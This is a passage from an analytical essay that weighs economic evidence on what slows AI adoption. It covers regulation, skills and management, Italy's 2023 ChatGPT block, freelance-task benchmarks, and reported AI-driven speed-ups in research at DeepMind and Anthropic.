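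For licensing, a cut of half could easily be too large, because licensed workers can use AI themselves, as the doctor in the clinic did. It could be too small where the law requires a licensed person for every minute of the job. The study can't settle this because it classifies each occupation only as regulated or unregulated, without examining which tasks the law reserves for licensed workers.

The amounts are also small. Thirty percent of 1.1% is about a third of a percentage point of TFP, spread over five years. A European economy that lost all of it would grow about 0.07 points a year more slowly. In *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025), a later post on the IMF's blog, the same team warns that rigid regulation risks losing even the moderate gains that AI offers in the near term. Their own calculation leaves Europe with around two-thirds of the gain. (They also note that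 they did not weigh the benefits of the rules, which exist to protect patients' safety and people's data, among other things.)

### What cheaper AI would do in the same formula

Sharing AI systems between firms would have a much larger effect on the same paper's estimates. The 23% adoption rate assumes that every firm builds its own system. Instead, one provider could serve each narrow industry, such as grocery stores, and rent the system out. Firms would then share the cost, and according to the computer-vision study, AI would be cost-effective for about 80% of exposed tasks. Because the formula multiplies by the adoption rate, the US gain would be about 3.5 times as large. In Europe, adoption would rise from 18% to 75% and the gain would roughly quadruple, to about 4.5% over five years.

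Removing all three sets of rules would make the gain about 1.5 times as large, even if the rules do as much damage as Misch and colleagues assume. So within this formula, the price of AI affects the gain considerably more than these rules do. The rental case is also more realistic today, since firms that use language models mostly pay a provider by subscription or by volume. But 80% may still not be the right figure, because a firm that rents a model also has to connect it to its own data and change how people work, and those costs may not fall as fast.

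However, the rules would be no less important if AI were cheap. If the European gain were 4.5%, the same 30% loss would be about 1.4 percentage points instead of a third of a point.

### The UK model

In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) model firms that choose when to adopt AI. Their model can therefore show how the effects of regulation change over time, which a fixed adoption rate can't.

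The model has 100 sectors, each with many tasks, and AI does some of the tasks better than others. A firm gives a task to AI once doing so costs less than paying the workers who do it now. Two parameters control this decision. The adoption cost, which is what a firm pays to buy AI, connect it to its systems and run it, falls linearly to a fifth of its starting level over 17 years. The task range is how much of a sector's work AI can usefully do. A subsidy would lower the adoption cost, whereas regulation, in this model, narrows the task range.

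Britain has no general AI law and leaves existing regulators to apply five broad principles. Bellon and colleagues therefore focus mostly on legal uncertainty. In their example, an AI system for recruiting health-care staff might fall under employment law, data protection, equality law and clinical governance at once, with no single regulator responsible for telling a firm whether it may use the system. Firms may not try to use such a system, and if they don't, regulators never get the experience they need to write clear rules.

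To put this into the model, they calculate how wide the task range would be without the constraint:

potential range = actual range / (1 − λ × ω)

Here λ is the overall strength of the constraint and ω measures how exposed a sector is to regulation, with an average of 1. They choose λ so that regulation holds back 20% of potential AI adoption, a figure from a survey of executives by the accounting firm PwC. If λ were 0.2, the potential range in an average sector would be 25% wider than the actual range. It would be 11% wider in a sector with half the average exposure, and 43% wider in a sector with one and a half times the average.

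The reform scenario closes half of this gap. Bellon and colleagues treat the other half as protection worth keeping, such as the requirement that a qualified professional stay responsible for clinical or legal decisions. The scenario therefore keeps reserved tasks reserved and only removes doubt about what firms may do. The total output that regulation withholds in the model would be larger than the reform's gain, perhaps about double. Bellon and colleagues give no evidence for the even split.

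The sector index is also questionable. It combines five measures from O*NET, a US database of occupations: responsibility for outcomes, responsibility for other people's health and safety, how serious a mistake would be, and how freely and how often workers make decisions. None of these measures legal restrictions. They describe jobs where errors are serious, and a firm would be slow to give such jobs to an unreliable machine even if no law applied. Bellon and colleagues point out that actual use of AI falls furthest short of its theoretical potential in sectors that score high on the index. One would expect this pattern whether the obstacle was regulation or AI's mistakes.

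### How much reform adds

The baseline assumes that AI will raise capital's share of income by ten percentage points, as automation did in Britain between 1980 and 2014, but in half the time. It uses the same 27% labour saving as Acemoglu. It also assumes that the government has already dealt with planning restrictions, high energy prices and the shortage of finance for growing firms. Some of these are also regulatory limits, so the estimated output loss from regulation excludes their effects. For example, Bellon and colleagues report that some data centres wait up to five years for a grid connection, but the baseline assumes this problem has already been solved.

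| | TFP, year 5 | TFP, year 10 | Output, year 5 | Output, year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline gain from AI | 0.53% | 1.40% | 3.26% | 7.96% |
| Added by regulatory reform (points) | 0.22 | 0.35 | 1.24 | 1.72 |
| Added by more AI skills (points) | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 1.58 |
| Reform as a share of the baseline | 41% | 25% | 38% | 22% |
| Skills as a share of the baseline | 28% | 22% | 25% | 20% |

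Output rises much more than TFP because firms also invest in computers, software and data centres to run the AI. Some of that spending buys services from foreign companies, so the output figures may overstate what Britain gains.

Bellon and colleagues value a loss of 2.72 points of output at about £82 billion a year. At that rate, the 1.24 points from regulatory reform in year 5 are worth roughly £37 billion a year. That is a large sum for clearer guidance, but the effect on growth is modest, since 1.72 points over ten years is less than 0.2 points a year.

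The skills scenario models an organisational limit. Firms need specialists to install AI, and as more firms adopt it, they bid up the specialists' wages. This makes adoption 15% more expensive by year 5 than it would otherwise be, and nearly 30% more expensive by year 10. Specialists' wages initially make up 30% of adoption costs, so these figures imply that the wages rise by about half in five years and double in ten. The policy uses training and immigration to halve the wage premium, which would take 27% more specialists by year 5 and 43% more by year 10.

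The estimated benefit of the skills policy is probably too high, especially in the later years, because it is based on the assumption that the number of specialists wouldn't respond to demand without the policy. If their wages were on the way to doubling, many more people would learn the trade, and AI agents that write code might do some of the work.

Bellon and colleagues say that the two policies together could raise the output gains from AI by two-thirds. The figures in the table add up to 63% of the baseline in year 5 and 41% in year 10, so the claim fits only year 5.

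### Does regulation become the dominant barrier?

Bellon and colleagues argue that as AI gets cheaper, regulatory uncertainty becomes the dominant constraint on adoption. They point out that the benefit of reform grows over time, from 0.22 points of TFP to 0.35. That is true, but the baseline grows faster. As a share of the baseline gain, the benefit of reform falls from 41% to 25%. The skills policy also catches up. In year 5 regulatory reform adds about one and a half times as much output as the skills policy, and in year 10 only 9% more. A barrier that was becoming dominant should pull away from the others. (If the skills figures are too high in later years, the catching up is partly an artefact. The fall from 41% to 25% isn't affected.)

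The fall probably occurs because reform both permanently widens the range of tasks open to AI and makes AI worth adopting sooner for tasks where it is close to cost-effective. In year 5, a large part of the economy is close to that point, so a modest widening of the range has a big effect. By year 10, cheaper AI has made adoption worthwhile for many of those tasks even without reform.

The better evidence for the argument comes from comparing regulatory reform with a subsidy. Bellon and colleagues calculate that cutting adoption costs by 9.5% would add as much TFP in year 5 as the reform does. By year 10, the subsidy adds 0.26 points and the reform 0.35, because a discount saves less as the price falls, while permission to use AI for a task keeps its value. This supports the narrower conclusion that clarifying the rules will do more good in the long run than making AI cheaper. It offers little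 evidence on how regulation compares with barriers other than cost.

It can also help to convert the gains into time. Between years 5 and 10, the baseline TFP gain grows by about 0.17 points a year. The 0.22 points that reform adds in year 5 are therefore what the economy would get anyway by waiting another 15 months or so. At the same pace, the 0.35 points in year 10 are worth about two years. The output figures give similar answers, 16 months and 22 months. On these numbers, the part of regulation that Bellon and colleagues would remove delays Britain's gains from AI by between one and two years, and the delay lengthens somewhat. (The model's other scenario, in which Britain has to pay more for foreign AI, does far more damage.)

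### Better AI is missing from the model

In the UK model, technology improves only by getting cheaper, and the range of tasks open to AI changes only if the rules change. Bellon and colleagues write that once adoption costs approach zero, the only remaining barriers will be regulatory, but they also say the task range excludes work that requires abilities AI lacks. The remaining barriers are therefore both legal and technical. The model can't show which is larger, because it has no scenario in which AI gains new abilities.

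If λ is 0.2, reform widens the average sector's task range by about an eighth. Because law and AI's abilities act through the same parameter, an improvement in AI that widened the range by an eighth in the same sectors would also add 0.22 points of TFP in year 5. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI's abilities are growing by an eighth every few months or every few years, but neither IMF study measures this growth rate.

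The 27% labour saving has the same problem. It describes people using the chatbots and assistants of 2023, which were far weaker than the agents whose arrival surprised Acemoglu. In Acemoglu's formula, doubling the saving to 54% would double both the gain and the amount that any rule withholds. The effect could be larger in the UK model, because more tasks would become worth automating at any given price.

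No other calibrated estimate from 2026 seems to include both legal limits and advancing technology. The two IMF studies find potential benefits of similar size from reform, with removal of the rules raising the European gain by about half and partial reform raising the British TFP gain by 41% in year 5. But these results don't confirm each other, because Bellon and colleagues rely on the same 27% and check their baseline against the European study's figures for the UK. The 20% is the closest either study comes to independent evidence on the strength of regulation.

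### Where the 20% comes from

In PwC's *Moving faster* (2025), a survey of 1,802 executives in 63 territories, 21% said compliance had affected their adoption of AI "to a great extent". Another 46% said it had to some extent, and 33% said not at all. Bellon and colleagues round the 21% to 20% and use it as the share of potential AI adoption that regulation prevents.

If a fifth of executives feel seriously held back, the lost adoption could be 5% or 40%, depending on how much AI each of their firms would otherwise use and how much adoption other firms lose. PwC's question also covered the growing complexity of compliance requirements in general, including those on money laundering, cybersecurity, tax and environmental reporting, rather than AI rules specifically. PwC asked it only of the 1,527 executives who had already said that compliance had become more complex. If the executives who weren't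 asked count as unaffected, the share who feel seriously held back falls to about 18%.

A quarter of the respondents were chief compliance officers, and another 14% were chief risk officers. Nearly three in ten worked in financial services, one of the most heavily regulated industries, so the sample wasn't typical of managers. The respondents also came from all over the world, but the model is of Britain.

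The same question covered ten other activities, and AI adoption ranked only fifth. Setting up and maintaining IT systems and data ranked first, with 34% reporting a great effect. If we interpreted that figure as Bellon and colleagues interpret the one for AI, it would mean compliance prevents a third of the IT systems that companies would otherwise have. If the true figure for AI were 10% instead of 20%, and λ fell with it from 0.2 to 0.1, the reform would widen the average sector's task range by less than 6% instead of 12.5%.

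## Surveys and cross-country studies of what holds firms back

The 20% in the UK model came from one question to executives about compliance in general. Other surveys cover several obstacles to AI at once. A few economists have compared firms' answers with their actual use of AI. This is a useful check because firms also complain about obstacles that aren't stopping them.

### Fifteen countries and twenty-four industries

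The most detailed comparison, by Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a survey of 157,000 firms with at least ten workers by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Each of its 1,400 data points is one industry in one country in one year, such as Italian construction in 2024, drawn from 24 industries in 15 EU countries in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Their strictest measure of adoption is the share of firms that use at least three types of AI, such as text mining, speech recognition and image recognition. That share rose from around 3% in 2021 to around 15% in 2025.

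Eurostat asks firms about eight obstacles to using AI, which Cette and colleagues sort into three groups. Close to a fifth of firms report a "mismatch", meaning they lack expertise or suitable data, their equipment is incompatible, or AI isn't useful for their business. About a tenth report legal uncertainty, privacy worries or ethical concerns. Only 4% say AI costs too much.

Danish firms might use a lot of AI for reasons unrelated to these obstacles, and software companies in every country use more than hotels do. The regression therefore gives each country, industry and year its own baseline. It tests whether adoption falls below that baseline where more firms report obstacles, after allowing for skills, regulation and the age of the workforce. A coefficient of −0.1 means that when an obstacle is one standard deviation more common, adoption is a tenth of a standard deviation lower. The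 table gives the results for firms using at least three types of AI, with standard errors in brackets. A coefficient at least about twice the size of its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Obstacle | Average of 2021–2024 | 2025 only | All years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mismatch | 0.028 (0.074) | −0.271 (0.101) | −0.122 (0.039) |
| Legal, ethical and privacy concerns | −0.160 (0.057) | 0.072 (0.089) | −0.014 (0.036) |
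| Cost | −0.111 (0.050) | 0.015 (0.064) | −0.011 (0.028) |

Up to 2024, industries with more legal, ethical and privacy concerns used less AI, and mismatch made no detectable difference. In 2025, industries with more mismatch used less AI, and the concerns made no detectable difference. Cette and colleagues think new technologies normally spread this way, with firms worrying first about whether they are allowed to use the technology and what it costs, and later about whether they have the people and data to use it well.

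The reversal is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Each of the two shifts is only a little over two standard errors. The obstacles also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate in the regression. When Cette and colleagues enter the obstacles one at a time, each one, including legal uncertainty, is associated with lower adoption. Eurostat also added generative AI to its list in 2025, which made it easier for a firm to count as using three types of AI.

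Meanwhile, more firms were naming legal obstacles. By 2025 legal uncertainty and data privacy had become the second most common complaints, after lack of expertise, even though they were no longer linked with low adoption. This may be because firms mostly name the obstacles they have run into. A firm that has never considered AI has no reason to ask a lawyer about it, while a firm that is adopting it probably has. Similarly, a firm discovers the shortage of AI specialists when it tries to hire one. Cette and colleagues tried to correct for this reporting bias by replacing each country's answers with the average from the other countries, and their results held.

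A second problem works in the opposite direction. The survey's item on cost counts firms that "do not use AI technologies because the costs seem too high". If the other items are similar, the survey would record no obstacles in an industry where every firm used AI, and part of the link between obstacles and low adoption would result from how the items are worded.

Mismatch also combines technical and organisational limits. A lack of expertise is organisational, but a firm that finds AI useless for its business may have met a technical limit. Cette and colleagues separated the four items and got −0.071 for expertise, −0.063 for incompatibility, −0.016 for data and −0.001 for usefulness. None of these is distinguishable from zero. The study therefore gives some evidence that non-legal obstacles held firms back in 2025, but hardly any on whether AI's own shortcomings were among them.

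### Rules that have nothing to do with AI

Firms may not think of every relevant rule when a survey asks about AI. Cette and colleagues therefore measured three kinds of regulation directly, mostly as they stood in 2018, before the recent boom:

- Dismissal rules. AI pays off more if a firm can reorganise its staff, and strict rules on hiring and firing make that expensive.
- Upstream rules. Limits on competition in energy, transport, communications, retail and business services can raise the prices that other industries pay for them.
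- Digital market rules. These include antitrust investigations, merger control and requirements for large platforms.

A national law affects a whole country, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else about that country. Cette and colleagues get round this by comparing industries that the law should affect to different degrees. If strict dismissal rules slow AI down, the gap between strict and lenient countries should be widest in industries where workers come and go quickly. The researchers use turnover figures from the United States, which European rules can't have influenced. For digital market rules, they compare industries by how digital their work is, and for upstream rules, by how much they buy from the regulated sectors.

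| Type of rule | All years | 2025 only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissal rules × staff turnover | −0.541 (0.170) | −0.700 (0.358) |
| Upstream rules | −0.083 (0.049) | −0.112 (0.114) |
| Digital market rules × digital intensity | −0.788 (0.403) | −2.758 (0.912) |

All three kinds of rules are associated with less use of AI. The result for dismissal rules is the most reliable and holds under several changes of method. The link for upstream rules is weaker, and the 2025 data alone can't confirm it. The coefficient for digital market rules is the largest, but Cette and colleagues call it only indicative because these rules differed little between countries in 2018, so a few unusual countries could drive the result.

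Dismissal rules do not necessarily matter four times as much as mismatch, even though 0.541 is more than four times 0.122. The figure for dismissal rules describes a change of one standard deviation in the product of strictness and turnover. Much of the variation in that product comes from differences between whole countries or whole industries, which the baselines already remove. The remaining differences are much smaller than one standard deviation, so they can explain only much smaller differences in adoption.

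Dismissal costs vary widely between countries. Bellon and colleagues cite an estimate that restructuring costs British firms the equivalent of 19 months' pay per employee, compared with 7.4 months in the United States and less than three in Denmark and Switzerland. Strict employment protection could also help AI spread, because firms have more reason to train workers who are likely to stay. The negative coefficient suggests that higher dismissal costs outweigh this benefit.

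If an AI project fails because dismissal law made it too expensive to reorganise the staff, the manager may well blame the organisation instead of the law. Surveys of legal worries may therefore understate how much general labour and market rules hold AI back. These rules may perhaps hold it back more than laws about AI do.

The study can't establish that last comparison. The EU's privacy law and AI Act apply in all 15 countries, so comparing those countries reveals little about the laws' effects. Most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions also weren't due to apply until after the data end. The 24 industries exclude finance, health care and education, and law firms are grouped with engineers and other professional services. The study is therefore good evidence about factories, shops and software companies but poor evidence about the professions with the most reserved tasks.

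### Thirty countries

Bellon and colleagues ran a simpler regression on the share of firms using AI in 30 countries in mid-2025 and found three factors associated with higher adoption. A country one standard deviation above average in human capital, which covers schooling and digital skills, has an adoption rate 5.7 percentage points higher than otherwise similar countries. The difference is 7.3 points for digital infrastructure and 1.9 points for openness to trade. Together, the three factors explain 76% of the differences in adoption between countries.

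Bellon and colleagues nonetheless rank skills first, followed by infrastructure and openness, because they count only the variation that each factor explains by itself. A rough calculation from their coefficients and standard errors puts this at 13% for skills, 9% for infrastructure and 4% for openness. Countries with well-educated workers also tend to have good networks, so roughly another 50% is shared among the factors, and the lead for skills is narrow.

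More importantly for the question of law, the regression contains no measure of AI regulation, so regulation had no chance to rank anywhere. The closest thing to it is an index of economic and policy uncertainty, which Bellon and colleagues add in a version with 26 countries. Adoption is two points lower where uncertainty is one standard deviation higher. (They also report that expensive electricity goes with lower adoption, but that link disappears once the regression includes uncertainty and income.)

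In mid-2025, 37% of firms in the EU used AI, compared with 36% in the United States and 34% in the UK. The UK had no general AI law, while the EU had the most ambitious one in the world, though much of it had not yet taken effect. If AI-specific law had been the main cause of differences in adoption between these economies, the EU should have been behind.

### Why British and German firms give different answers

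Bellon and colleagues also reviewed surveys of British businesses and concluded that regulation "never ranks as the main barrier" for firms as a whole. But it always features prominently, especially among large firms and in regulated sectors. In one survey for the government, nearly 60% of respondents named regulatory and policy obstacles. Airports, railways and financial institutions complained that regulators weren't keeping up with AI, which made the firms more cautious about using it. Others were unsure which copyrighted data they could use. Skill shortages are regularly among the top barriers.

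Regulation tied for first among the obstacles to using AI that firms in Germany named in a 2025 survey by the digital industry association Bitkom. In the survey, 53% of firms named legal hurdles and unclear rules, 53% named a lack of technical know-how, and 51% named a lack of staff.

The ranking of obstacles depends partly on how the survey divides up the answers. Bitkom offers two answers for missing skills, one for know-how and one for staff, but only one for all legal problems, from outright bans to confusion about the rules. At least 53% of firms must have chosen one or both of the skills answers, and the share is probably a good deal higher, because some firms lack staff but not know-how. If Bitkom had a single answer for skills, like the official British survey that Bellon and colleagues use, Germany's ranking might look like Britain's.

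The subject of the question matters too. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, DIHK (2026), asked about obstacles to digitalisation in general. Lack of time came up at 58% of companies, and legal uncertainty at just under a third. The previous year's edition, DIHK's *Digitalisierung in Deutschland* (2025), has the full list:

| Obstacle to digitalisation | Share of German companies |
| --- | --- |
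| Time | 60% |
| Complexity | 54% |
| Money | 42% |
| Security risks | 34% |
| Lack of IT specialists | 32% |
| Legal uncertainty | 31% |
| Acceptance and training needs among staff | 31% |
| Acceptance by customers and partners | 15% |

Legal uncertainty ranks near the bottom here. But when DIHK asked about using data in the same survey, the headline of its report named legal uncertainty as one of the main obstacles. The same companies can rank law low or high depending on what they are asked about.

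Bitkom's *Datenschutz stoppt Innovationen in 6 von 10 Unternehmen* (2026), which asks only about law, reports that data protection has stopped innovations at six in ten German companies and that four in ten have repeatedly had to give up plans. Almost half say the EU's privacy law prevents them from using innovations available abroad. These high numbers probably reflect real frustration, but they concern innovation of all kinds and don't compare data protection with any other obstacle. Bitkom published them while calling for looser EU data rules.

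The choice of firms could widen the gap further. Large firms and firms in regulated industries name regulation as an obstacle more often, so it will rank higher in a sample with more of them. Some of the difference between the two countries may also be real, because the AI Act applies in Germany but not in Britain.

A broader euro-area study, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), gives results closer to the British ones. Firms in the study that use little or no AI most often blame a lack of skills, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with their existing systems.

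In September 2026, 57% of German firms with at least 20 employees used AI, almost three times as many as two years earlier, according to Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026) reports that a growing number felt slowed down by European regulation over the same period. Adoption might have grown even faster without the rules, but they haven't stopped firms from starting to use AI. Few firms have banned AI because of legal worries, judging by ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI*, a German business survey from May 2026.

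### Using AI and relying on it

In November 2025 the US Census Bureau changed its business survey to ask whether firms used AI in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services. Reported adoption rose substantially (van Ark 2026, *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework*), although neither the law nor the technology had changed.

Van Ark's review contains even larger gaps. Official surveys mostly find that 10% to 20% of firms use AI, while a McKinsey survey of large organisations found 88%. In a study by Bick and colleagues, 43% of American workers said they used generative AI, but under a narrow definition only 7% of American firms used AI in production. The European figures were 32% and 4%. Workers can try a chatbot without telling their employer, so a company may not know how much AI its staff use.

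*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney and colleagues, 2024) analysed American firms' answers to Census Bureau surveys from late 2023 and early 2024. The most common reason for not using AI was that it didn't apply to the business. That looks like a technical limit rather than a legal or organisational one, but the firms were judging much weaker systems than today's, and some may not have known what AI could do for them.

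Bick and colleagues also found that differences in occupation, industry, firm size and similar characteristics account for about 55% of the 11-point gap between American and European workers. Adding differences in management, especially whether employers encourage and support the use of AI, raises the explained share to up to about 80%. That would leave only around two points for everything else, including the law. But the management figure could include some of the law's effect, because an employer worried about privacy fines has a reason not to encourage AI.

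British data give more direct evidence that management matters. Poquiz and colleagues found that firms with better management in 2020 were more likely to have adopted AI by 2023, after allowing for size, age, industry and location. Adopting AI later can't have caused the better management in 2020, but something else, such as ambitious owners, could have caused both.

A weakness of all these studies is that they mostly record whether people use AI and collect little data on how much they use it. Only about 7% of euro-area firms told the European Central Bank that they use AI intensively. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed around 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that about 70% of firms used AI, but average use was about an hour and a half a week, and around 90% of the executives had seen no effect on productivity.

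Adoption rates could hide a large effect of regulation because they count any use of AI. Suppose a clinic uses AI to schedule appointments, but the law forbids it from using AI to diagnose patients. The clinic counts as an adopter, just like a software company whose AI agents write most of its code. Adoption rates could hide a technical limit in the same way if AI is good at scheduling but bad at diagnosis. They are therefore decent evidence on what stops firms from trying AI, but weak evidence on what stops AI from raising output.

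### Italy's month without ChatGPT

A sudden ban avoids some of these problems because it changes the law without changing the technology. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and age checks.

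In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the block. They tracked more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians searched more for ways around the block and made more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

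The 50% figure is a poor estimate of what ChatGPT was worth to them, because some of the lost time probably went into finding a way round the block and two days is a very short period. A later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 users. It found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

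The workaround is the more useful finding today. The authority could make OpenAI block Italian connections, but it couldn't easily stop a programmer from appearing to be in another country. A hospital would have had much more trouble getting around the ban, since its managers answer for how it handles patients' data and a regulator can inspect its records. A ban like this may therefore disrupt organisations already under close supervision the most, and work that individuals can do on their own laptops the least.

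## Measured performance in work that no law reserves for people

Most work that people can do alone on a laptop needs no licence. Anyone may design a logo, edit a podcast or write a program for a paying client, and the client may use AI instead. If the client doesn't, the reason is usually technical or organisational. This makes such work a useful comparison group for medicine and law, where legal limits also apply and are hard to separate from technical and organisational ones.

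### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The projects include game development, product design, architecture, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

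An agent receives the client's brief and accompanying files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

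The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page about the company's newest model, lists the scores of four more recent agents. The project counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| AI agent or model | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
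| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

In October 2025, the best agent failed 234 of the 240 projects. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 failed 141. Some of the projects come from licensed fields, such as architecture, but the judges assess only the quality of the work, so repealing every licensing law would not have changed either result.

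The automation rate counts a $50 logo the same as a $10,000 animation, but dollar value matters more for growth. Manus completed six projects, or 2.5% of the total, and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Fable 5.2's share of the money could also be below its 41% automation rate.

### What the agents got wrong

Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the judges' written reasons in about 400 evaluations and found that 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted files and 15% were inconsistent. Some had more than one of these problems. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one view to the next.

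The paper attributes many of the failures to the agents' inability to check their own work and fix the mistakes. This problem was worst where checking meant looking at the work or using it, as with a building model or a video game. The agents did best on sound effects, logos, written reports and the code for interactive charts.

Those agents date from 2025. Software can detect an empty file or a video of the wrong length, so these faults were probably the first to be fixed. If so, the 141 projects that Fable 5.2 fails mostly have problems of quality. Better vision may explain some of its progress. It scores 73% on a test of reading charts, up from 45% for Fable 5.1. But GPT-6 Astra scores 71% on the same test and passes only half as many freelance projects, so better vision can't explain all of the progress.

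AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work in Anthropic's table, shows no such leap. Fable 5.2 scores 66% and Opus 5.5 scores 61%, but Opus is slightly ahead in the test's relative ranking of the models. The doubling on the Remote Labor Index may therefore overstate how much more useful Fable 5.2 is in an ordinary office.

### How fast the gap is closing

A success rate can't keep growing 16-fold a year, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success. These rose 27-fold in 13 months, from 1 to 39 to about 0.7 to 1. At that pace, the best model would pass 90% of the projects in about ten more months. But this estimate depends heavily on a single model's result. If Opus 5.5's 21% is a better guide to the trend, reaching 90% would take about a year and a half. Either estimate could be badly wrong, since the last projects may be much harder than the first.

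What a client saves also depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a client gives the median project to AI, checks the result and hires a freelancer if it fails. The judges needed 11.4 minutes on average to evaluate a deliverable. With a 2.5% success rate, the client would save about six minutes of human work per project, hardly worth the trouble. With 41.3%, the saving is about four and a half hours out of 11.5. (This ignores the price of the AI and assumes that it succeeds as often on long projects as on short ones.)

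The judges could compare the work with a professional's version, which a real client wouldn't have. If checking took three hours, the time saved with Fable 5.2 would fall to less than two hours, and a client who tried this in 2025 would have lost nearly three. A firm that can't quickly tell good work from bad therefore gains much less from the same model. This organisational limit could explain some of the slow adoption in the surveys, even where AI is good enough.

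The 41% also isn't the share of remote work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs done in a team, such as project management. These omissions probably make AI look more capable than it is. They also left out back-end programming, which is some of the work AI does best, because it was hard to judge on their web platform.

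### Software

Programmers rarely need a licence, and AI is unusually good at their work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrote its roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone can read carefully, so the supervision must have relied largely on automatic tests. Such testing suits a port because the old program already shows what the new one should do.

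AI wrote 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as of September 2026, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. But only 11.9% of the changes that engineers submitted for merging counted as fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions.

The 88.1% is a share of changes, not hours. A change that took three one-line instructions counts the same as one that an engineer spent a week correcting. The figure therefore doesn't mean that people still do 88% of the work, and DeepMind's engineers could be saving a great deal of time on nearly every change.

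DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also finds that some parts of the research are being automated while people remain involved.

Huxiu explains the difference with Amdahl's law, computer engineers' version of the weak-link argument. If writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so it runs about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers must still choose the question, wait for the experiment to run and work out what the result means.

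A speed-up of 1.7 would surely be significant, though, so coding may make up less of the research than this, or something else may be offsetting the gain. Huxiu's second explanation is diminishing returns. Once researchers have found the easy improvements, each further one takes many more experiments and much more computing power. AI could then be helping a lot even though progress is no faster than before.

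This would also reconcile the October report with remarks by DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. AI can be a major cause of progress without making it faster than before. The two accounts may also differ because a large speed-up is worrying in a safety assessment but flattering in an interview about new products.

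### Evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence against DeepMind's finding comes from another laboratory, Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, staff and computing power and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The team tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the increase, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace about 1.8-fold. It is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change.

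The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the team includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The data mostly cover tasks with clear answers, where one would expect AI to help most.

AI laboratories have close to ideal conditions for adopting AI quickly. They have the best models before anyone else, their staff know how to use them, and the law reserves hardly any of their programming for people. Even so, the measured speed-ups there range from nothing significant to somewhat under threefold. A lasting doubling of speed would be enormous by the standards of economic growth, but removing legal barriers elsewhere probably wouldn't give hospitals or insurers a larger speed-up than the laboratories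 have achieved.

Rules may come to restrict even this work. According to Huxiu, Amodei proposed on 30 November that Congress require a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days in which a laboratory couldn't use a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next generation. If a laboratory produced such a model every six months, its researchers would work with the previous one for a third to half of the time.

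### Why work that software can check comes first

When a computer can check an answer, an agent can keep trying until it gets one right. An agent that solves a problem on one attempt in five has a 99% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 20 independent attempts, and an automatic test can find that answer without anyone looking at the others. Without the test, a person has to examine the attempts one by one, so the work can go only as fast as that person can check it.

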